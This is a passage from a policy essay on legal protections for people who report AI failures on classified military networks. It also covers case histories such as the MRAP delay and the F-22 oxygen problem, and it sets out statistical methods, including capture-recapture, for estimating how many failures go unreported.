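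A programme manager can also retaliate without touching an operator's clearance, by removing them from the list of people admitted to a special access programme. The ban on retaliation should cover this, because it applies to "access determinations", which the statute defines to include decisions about need to know. But these lists are supposed to be short, so the manager can easily give another reason for removing someone.

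### Telling someone without a clearance

An operator who gives classified details of an AI failure to an uncleared person loses protection under all of these laws and may commit a crime. This covers disclosures to journalists and to most of a developer's staff, including an uncleared engineer who built the model and could fix it quickly. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for disclosing national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst who gave a journalist documents about drone strikes, was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021. He said he had wanted the public to know how many bystanders the strikes killed, but that motive was not a defence under American law.

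A conversation can also be legal but unprotected. A sergeant who describes an unclassified fault to a company engineer breaks no rule if the unit permits such contact. But the engineer is not a recipient listed in 10 USC 1034, so a commander who punished the sergeant for that conversation might not be breaking that law. The sergeant can solve this by sending the same report to a superior or an inspector general, preferably before talking to the engineer, and keeping a lawful record of the date.

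Civilian employees outside the intelligence agencies have more freedom to report unclassified faults, and may even be able to tell the press. They should get legal advice first, because some statutes also restrict the disclosure of unclassified information, and details that are harmless on their own may be classified when combined.

### Is "the model is often wrong" a danger or mismanagement?

Congress wrote these laws with corrupt contracts and negligent officials in mind. A model can fail without anyone breaking a law or wasting money, and most people who report such a failure have to rely on "danger" or "gross mismanagement" as the legal grounds for protection.

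Teresa Chambers, who led the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was putting people at risk on parkways and in parks. In 2010 a federal appeals court found in her favour. To decide whether she had disclosed a "substantial and specific danger", it considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. But the harm has to be more than a guess, and an operator who reports only that "the model is often wrong" hasn't shown how likely, how soon or how serious the harm would be.

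The board that hears federal employees' cases defines gross mismanagement as management action that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to the agency's ability to do its work. The courts have added that a decision is not gross mismanagement if reasonable people could disagree about it. This is a serious obstacle for people who report AI failures, because reasonable people disagree about how much error to accept from almost any useful model.

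If a language model writes some dates in the wrong order and analysts correct them in seconds, the error is neither a danger nor gross mismanagement. A contractor's employee who is punished for reporting it probably has no case under 10 USC 4701. A service member who reports it to an inspector general is still protected, because that protection does not depend on the subject of the report.

**A failure that damages the work.** The same model leaves the most important intercept out of one summary in 20, so analysts reread everything and fall two days behind. The programme office has test results that show the problem but still orders units to use the tool. Deaths are possible, but only through a long chain of events, so "danger" is doubtful. An employee could argue gross mismanagement because the office knew about the fault and the delay harms the mission. The office would reply that a tool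 that gets 19 summaries in 20 right is worth keeping. An intelligence analyst has a stronger case than a defence contractor's employee because the analyst only has to show "mismanagement", which need not be gross.

**Likely deaths.** The image detector labels a quarter of ambulances at dusk as military trucks. Suppose crews across a region see 40 ambulances at dusk each month and catch 19 of every 20 wrong labels. They would then miss

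40 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.5 labels a month,

or one every two months. A crew would not fire on every vehicle it had misidentified, but the harm is likely enough, near enough and serious enough to meet the court's test. If the programme office has known for weeks and warned nobody, the report probably shows gross mismanagement too.

Even that last example may not count as a danger to "public" health or safety, the term the statutes use. The civil service board has accepted dangers to a small group of government personnel, but it is less clear that foreign patients in an ambulance count as the public. The crew can avoid this question by also reporting that a rule was broken. If the programme office had restricted the detector to daylight and a unit used it at dusk, the report is evidence of a breach. Targeting without proper checks may also violate the law of war, which American forces must follow.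 They must also report suspected violations of it.

The House draft's definition of a covered AI incident would remove much of this difficulty by protecting good-faith reports of the failure itself. Until a similar definition becomes law, operators should write down the condition, the likely harm and the date they warned someone. The crew's complaint to the inspector general, with its reports of 3 and 17 March, already contains all three.

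### How complaints of retaliation fare

The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the military services receive well over 1,000 complaints of retaliation a year. They dismiss most after an initial review and find retaliation in a minority of the cases they investigate fully.

GAO reported in 2012 that the military cases took an average of 451 days, although the law sets a target of 180. In 2015 it reported that the average had risen to 526 days for cases closed in fiscal years 2013 and 2014. In about half of the investigations closed in 2013, it also found no evidence that the inspector general had sent the required letter telling the service member about the delay. These figures are more than ten years old and may have improved, but they show that investigations can run far past a legal deadline. A service member who waits 526 days can receive another annual evaluation from the officer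 they accused.

The best-known figure for intelligence agencies is worse. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review of 190 retaliation complaints at six agencies between 2010 and 2016. The agencies found in favour of the whistleblower in one case (about 0.5 percent), which took 742 days.

It would be surprising if 189 of 190 complaints had no merit, so staff who hear that figure have good reason to doubt the protection. But the low rate does not prove that investigators are unfair. Some people complain of retaliation to avoid discipline they deserve, and others cannot connect their report to what happened later. Agencies also settle some strong cases before a finding.

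Civilian employees have a separate board. From January 2017 to March 2022, it had too few members to decide appeals, and some whistleblowers with good cases waited five years before anyone could rule on them. None of these sources separates complaints about faulty technology from other complaints, so they don't show whether people who report faulty technology do better or worse than people who report fraud.

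### Franz Gayl and the armoured trucks

In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq submitted an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), heavy trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect the blast of a buried bomb. The command in Quantico, Virginia, that handled such requests let this one lapse, and Marines continued to travel in armoured Humvees, whose flat undersides took the full force of an explosion.

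Franz Gayl, a retired Marine major, was a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps. He learned about the request while serving in Iraq in 2006 and 2007, raised it inside the Pentagon, and then took it to senators and the press. In May 2007 Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, made MRAPs the department's most urgent purchase. In early 2008 Gayl completed a study in which he blamed the delay on gross mismanagement and estimated that it had caused hundreds of deaths.

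The Pentagon's inspector general reported in December 2008 that Quantico had not developed a response to the request, sought funding or passed it to the council that should have considered it. Gayl's estimate of deaths is harder to confirm. Marine leaders had argued that armoured Humvees were the quickest protection available in 2005. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later found that MRAPs saved few more lives than cheaper armoured vehicles, although Gates and many soldiers strongly disagreed. Gayl could be right that officials mishandled the request even if he was wrong about the number of lives.

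His superiors reprimanded him and gave him poor evaluations. In October 2010, nearly two years after the inspector general confirmed his main allegation, the Marine Corps suspended his clearance and sent him home, accusing him of using an unauthorised flash drive in a secure computer. A year later it proposed to stop his pay.

The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal civilians, asked the civil service board to block Gayl's unpaid suspension. The board did so in October 2011, and the Marine Corps let him return to work and restored his clearance. Gayl and the Marine Corps settled in 2014, about seven years after he first spoke publicly. Under *Egan*, the board could have protected his salary but could not have ordered the Marine Corps to restore his clearance. Anyone could understand from unclassified evidence why a V-shaped hull was safer, an advantage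 that an operator of a secret AI tool would lack.

### The F-22 pilots

From 2008, some pilots of the F-22, an Air Force stealth fighter, became dizzy or confused in flight, as if short of oxygen. In November 2010, Captain Jeff Haney's air supply failed over Alaska, and he died when his F-22 crashed. Air Force investigators mainly blamed Haney for not switching to emergency oxygen in time. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2013 that the evidence did not support their findings.

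The Air Force grounded its F-22s for more than four months in 2011, failed to find the cause and let them fly again, but the symptoms continued. Captain Joshua Wilson and Major Jeremy Gordon, of the Virginia Air National Guard, refused to fly the aircraft, and on 6 May 2012 they appeared in uniform on CBS's *60 Minutes* to explain why. They had also gone to Congressman Adam Kinzinger, who was also a Guard pilot.

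Two days after the broadcast, an Air Force general told a Senate subcommittee that the service would treat both men as protected whistleblowers. Within another week, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta had ordered F-22s to stay close enough to an airfield to land quickly and told the Air Force to speed up work on a backup oxygen system. By July the Air Force had traced most of the trouble to a valve that inflated the pilots' pressure vests at the wrong time, which made it hard to breathe. A filter that the Air Force had added during its search for contaminated air made the problem worse by restricting the pilots' air supply.

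10 USC 1034 protected the pilots' contact with Congress but not their television interview. The public promise probably helped them more than either, though Wilson later complained that superiors had retaliated against him anyway. The pilots' report was hard to prove because it rested on how they felt in the cockpit. An operator may face a similar problem when sure that a model has become less reliable but unable to say why. But the pilots could describe their symptoms on television without revealing a secret, while an operator of a classified AI system could seldom describe a problem publicly without doing so.

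### New laws for AI workers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal law written specifically to protect AI company employees who report problems. A bipartisan group led by Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and the Senate sent it to its health, education and labour committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) shows no further action by June 2026.

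The bill would protect an employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Including national security is useful because a model that misleads analysts about an enemy's missiles clearly threatens it, but may not count as a danger to "public health or safety" under the contractor statute. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and one who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay.

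In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending it to contractors. The Senate then failed to bring that bill to the floor. POGO notes that senators may negotiate with the House using only their committee's text, in which case the amendment would be included only if the negotiators chose to add it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff of the largest AI developers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A field engineer who sees a military crew struggling with a model may therefore not qualify. A covered employee's safety warning is also protected only if the risk is catastrophic, which Sayidali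 and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The ambulance detector would fall far short of that threshold. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which rules out most military uses.

Neither measure would do much for classified work. Both cover companies and their staff, so they would not help a soldier or an intelligence officer. An engineer at a developer could rely on the federal bill when reporting a danger on a secret contract, but would still have to find a recipient with the right clearance and a need to know. The bill would give the engineer a claim against the company, but *Egan* would probably still prevent a court from restoring a revoked clearance.

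### The Tshwane Principles and a public-interest defence

Some lawyers argue that people should sometimes be able to reveal secrets to the public when every official route has failed. The fullest statement of this view is the Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information, usually called the Tshwane Principles, which 22 organisations and academic centres issued in 2013. They do not bind any government.

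Their list of subjects is wider than the American one. It includes dangers to public health and safety, violations of the law of war, and mismanagement, which need not be gross. A person normally has to report internally or to an independent overseer first. They may go public if that body refuses to investigate properly or does not answer within a reasonable time, or if there is a serious and imminent risk to life. They may reveal only what is necessary, and must reasonably believe that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm. Someone who falls outside these rules could still argue in court that the benefit was greater than the damage.

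The ambulance crew might qualify, because it warned the programme office twice and heard nothing for weeks while lives were at risk. If an inspector general also failed to act, the crew could disclose that the office had ignored a dangerous fault. The crew would find it much harder to justify publishing the images, the version number and the hour at which the detector fails.

Governments have serious arguments against a public interest defence. An operator sees only a small part of an operation and may not know that a seemingly harmless detail reveals a source, or that the office has already prepared a correction. If a jury decides that the operator was wrong to publish a secret, the disclosure cannot be undone. A trial could also force prosecutors to choose between dropping the case and revealing more secrets to prove the damage. Allies have less reason to share intelligence if thousands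 of people may each decide when the public interest outweighs secrecy.

Supporters reply that the defence would still discourage most operators from publishing, because they would risk prison if the court rejected it, which should deter all but the most confident. Judges can hear secret evidence in closed sessions, and the duty to report internally gives the agency a chance to correct the fault first. Supporters add that the present system also relies on biased judgement, because officials who decide what to keep secret may be hiding their own mistakes.

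Canada's secrecy law gives certain intelligence staff a limited public-interest defence if they disclose a crime by an official. They must normally first tell the head of their agency, then an independent review body, and wait a reasonable time for a response. The defence would rarely cover an AI failure, because a faulty model is not a crime. In 2020, Britain's Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended a public-interest defence for breaches of the Official Secrets Act, but the National Security Act that Parliament passed in 2023 does not include one.

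The security argument against disclosing an AI failure is strong while the fault remains, but much weaker once the programme office has corrected or withdrawn the model. A narrower defence could protect a person who, after trying the official routes, reveals only that an office received a warning about a danger to life and had not acted on it by a certain date.

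## Estimating how many failures go unreported

Operators who have a legal right to report failures may not use it. If a programme office receives three reports about an image detector in a year, the detector may be working well, or crews may have seen a hundred failures and reported only three. To find out which, someone has to look for failures by a method that doesn't rely on operators, then check how many of those failures operators had already reported.

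### What hospital staff left out

No one has published a measurement of how many AI failures go unreported on classified networks. The best evidence comes from American hospitals, where junior staff also work under powerful seniors and a report may expose the reporter's own mistake.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, estimates how much patient harm hospital staff report. Investigators took a random sample of 780 patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and record specialists screened the patients' files, and doctors reviewed the suspicious ones. This review identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. Investigators then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting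 system contained the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and staff had reported 40 of them, or 14 percent, although every hospital had a reporting system.

Serious harm did not make a report more likely. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. Hospital managers thought that staff had not seen 62 percent of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, which often cause harm. The managers were explaining, about two years later, why other people had not reported events, and they may not have known whether staff were afraid to. Still, their explanation suggests that AI operators may stop reporting an error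 that a model makes every day.

HHS OIG repeated the study with patients who left hospital in October 2018. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) states that hospitals answered for 266 harm events and had captured 94 of them, or 35 percent. They had missed 49 percent, and the rest were unclear. The 35 percent is not comparable with the earlier 14 percent, because the later study also counted events in other surveillance systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had most often found the captured events by reviewing records (54 percent) or monitoring patients in real time (40 percent). Much of the increase may therefore have come from hospitals looking for harm, as the FBI's auditors did with searches, and not from staff reporting it.

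An independent check also misses some failures. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a study of Dutch hospitals, warns that the number of events found in patient records depends heavily on how much reviewers agree, and that staff may have reported some events the reviewers missed. Auditors who read an AI system's logs will have the same problems.

### Military medicine and chatbot users

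GAO's *Military Health Care* (2026) describes how a reporting system can miss events for reasons other than fear. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the Army recorded 619 patient safety events in field hospitals and similar settings, and the Navy recorded 163. But the Army had set up its reporting system for only one region, from the Middle East to Central and South Asia. Elsewhere, staff could report up the chain of command, but not anonymously. Navy crews often had no connection at sea, and their paper records did not always reach the database. The Navy's low total is therefore poor evidence of safer care. GAO had no independent count of events, so nobody can calculate what share these services reported.

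Some failures go unreported because nobody notices them. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79 percent of failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When newer models' answers replaced the 2024-era ones, there were far fewer failures, but most were still invisible in this sense. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 85.6 percent of failures were invisible among the least skilled users and 22.1 percent among highly skilled ones, who challenged the model more.

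These users had no duty to report anything, and some may have noticed an error without mentioning it, so the percentages are not reporting rates. But they suggest that a unit could send more reports after good training simply because its operators notice more errors.

### Capture-recapture

Suppose that operators report 40 failures of the image detector in a month. Auditors who have not seen the reports check the detector's logs and stored images and find 50 failures, of which ten are also on the operators' list. The auditors therefore found ten of the operators' 40, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all failures, then 50 is a quarter of the total, and

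estimated total = 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200.

On this estimate, operators reported a fifth of the failures. The two lists together contain 80 different failures, so about 120 are on neither.

This method is called capture-recapture. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to a biologist who wanted to count fish entering a Danish fjord in 1896. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that others have used it to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs. In medicine, *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* applied it to drug-induced kidney injuries in France. A database of voluntary reports had identified only 6.1 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the researchers' own group of patients.

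With an overlap of only ten, the estimate of 200 is rough. A common correction for small samples, the Chapman formula, gives

(40 + 1) × (50 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 189,

with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 108 to 271. Operators could therefore have reported anything from 15 to 37 percent of the failures. Webster and Kemp argue that the usual formulas often give totals that are too small, and their own gives about 207 here. The choice of formula matters much less than the size of the overlap, which auditors can increase by checking more logs.

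All these formulas assume independence, meaning the audit is no more likely to find a failure that an operator has reported than any other failure. This is rarely true, because obvious failures are easier for both operators and auditors to find. The table shows how the same three counts could arise if there were really 400 failures.

| Kind of failure | True number | Operators report | Auditors find | On both lists |
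|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Subtle | 360 | 24 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The auditors found half of the obvious failures but only one in 12 of the subtle ones, and most of the overlap consists of obvious failures. The formula still gives 200, but the true number is 400, so operators reported a tenth of the failures instead of the fifth that the formula implies. Applying the formula to each row separately would give the right answer, 40 plus 360, but the overlap of two among subtle failures is too small to trust. For this reason, *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which used capture-recapture to count betting markets, treated its result as a diagnostic, not a total.

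The estimate can also be too high. If the clocks in the logs are wrong and an analyst fails to recognise two of the ten shared failures, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 250. The estimate will also be too high if operators mostly report problems that leave no trace in the logs. It leaves out failures that neither method could detect, such as a wrong label on a vehicle that nobody looked at again.

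The programme office can reduce these errors by giving operators and auditors the same definition of a failure and the same dates. Auditors should choose logs at random, because if they start with the days operators complained, they will mostly find failures that were already reported.

### Other signs of a working channel

The office can plant a known fault and see who reports it. Airports do something similar when software adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. An exercise could include recorded images with deliberately wrong labels. If 16 of 20 crews reject the label but only six report it, most crews can recognise the fault, and the weakness is in reporting. Nobody should plant a fault in a live operation, where a crew might act on it. The exercise will overstate how often crews report faults if a commander warns them or the planted error is easier to spot than real ones.

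Response times show whether anyone is reading the reports. The office should measure how long it takes to send a personal acknowledgement and how long it takes to get a corrected version running on the operator's network. Automatic acknowledgements shouldn't count, because they don't show that anyone has read the report. The average time to close a case can mislead because it leaves out cases that are still open. If an office fixes three faults in 5, 10 and 15 days and leaves two others open for 200 days, its average is ten days. The military's medical procedures set a goal of closing 80 percent of patient safety reports within 30 days, which an office could meet by closing the easy ones and neglecting the rest.

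Officials may also lose track of whether a problem was fixed. GAO's *DOD Health Care* (2018) found that the Defense Health Agency had received 27 follow-up reports on corrective action for the 319 most serious medical events of 2016. Some events did not require a follow-up report, and the agency did not know how many required reports were missing.

If junior operators do 80 percent of the work with a tool but send only 30 percent of the reports, they may be keeping quiet because of their rank. In the first hospital study, nurses sent 31 of the 40 reports. A low junior share can also have a harmless cause, such as a watch supervisor writing up whatever the shift has noticed. A commander can inflate the junior share by having a junior analyst sign the supervisor's reports.

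A unit that reports no failures is worth visiting, but it may not be hiding anything. If a unit of its size and workload would normally send four reports a quarter, and reports arrive independently, the chance of none is about 2 percent. Among 50 such units, about one would report nothing in a given quarter by chance. *Trust but verify*, a study of circumcision clinics in Zimbabwe, found that only one of six sites had records that all agreed, and that site had recorded no complications in three months. When researchers observed care directly, they found higher complication rates than the routine reports showed, and they estimated that the six sites might have missed about 3,000 complications in three years. A unit that knows zeros prompt a visit can avoid one by sending a single trivial report each quarter.

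Repeat reports of a closed fault suggest that the fix failed or never reached the unit. They are also encouraging, because operators who had given up on the channel would not write again. An office can hide repeats by logging each as a new fault, so analysts should compare the descriptions and version numbers themselves.

Anonymous surveys can ask operators directly whether they have seen a failure and kept quiet. They miss failures that nobody noticed, and people who distrust the channel may not answer the survey either. Operators who log in under their own names may doubt that it is anonymous. One solution is to have each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any individual. If 65 percent answer "yes", the share *p* who have kept quiet follows from

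0.5 + 0.5*p* = 0.65, so *p* = 0.30.

The coin flips add a lot of noise. With 100 respondents, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the method suits a whole service better than a small unit. Commanders can still spoil the result by telling people what to answer.

### When low numbers earn rewards

The US government publishes each nursing home's rate of falls with major injury, based on the homes' own reports. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury and Hospitalization* (2025) compared the homes' records with hospital bills. The homes had failed to report 18,369 of the 42,236 serious falls that put a resident in hospital. Homes with the lowest published rates had failed to report almost two-thirds of these falls, compared with about one-third for homes with the highest rates. One large New York home with the top rating of five stars had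 reported three of its 13 such falls.

HHS OIG did not establish why homes left out falls. Part of the pattern is expected, since leaving out falls lowers a home's rate. But a family that chose a home for its low rate would often have chosen one that kept poor records. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found a similar problem among agencies that care for people at home.

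A commander whose evaluation improves when the unit reports few AI failures also has an incentive to keep reports down. The commander can discourage reports openly or call every failure a user error. Rewarding units for high numbers would instead produce many trivial reports. A fairer measure is the share of failures found by auditors that the unit had already reported. If auditors find 20 failures in each of two units, and one unit had reported 15 of them while the other had reported only one, the first unit's reporting is much better even though it reported more failures. The auditors must control the logs, or a commander could improve this figure too by deleting evidence of unreported failures.

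People can fear even a fair measure if it affects their careers. The Air Force forbids statistical comparisons of units based on nuclear safety reports. An AI programme could adopt a milder rule that lets safety staff use each unit's figures to decide where to offer help, but not share them with anyone who writes evaluations.

### What to run in secret and what to publish

All of these checks can run inside a classified network if a few auditors have access to the programmes concerned.

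| Check | How to run it on the network | What the department could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Log audit with capture-recapture | Auditors compare the two lists where the logs are stored | Estimated share of failures reported, with its range |
| Planted faults | Exercises with recorded images | Share that crews reported, but not what the faults were |
| Response times | The reporting system records the dates | Typical times, and the share of reports open for over 90 days |
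| Reports by rank | Safety staff record the rank, then delete the name | Junior operators' share across a whole service |
| Silent units | Safety staff compare reports with hours of use | Nothing about individual units |
| Repeat reports | Analysts match descriptions and versions | Share of closed faults that returned |
| Anonymous survey | A form on the network, or paper in a secure room | Percentages for large groups |

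GAO has already divided figures this way for military medicine. It published three-year totals for each service but left out its detailed results because the department considered the data sensitive. For AI, a department-wide percentage would reveal much less than counts by system or by month, and it could go in the annual reports to Congress that the House draft would require.

A published total should also be labelled as a count of reported failures, not of all failures. The Military Health System, which runs the department's hospitals, once listed serious events by hospital and explained that any hospital not on the list "did not report any", which correctly leaves open whether any had occurred. The department should also keep the same programmes in its totals from year to year where it can. If it adds a secret programme to one year's total and publishes the old total beside it, anyone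 can subtract one from the other to infer that programme's count.
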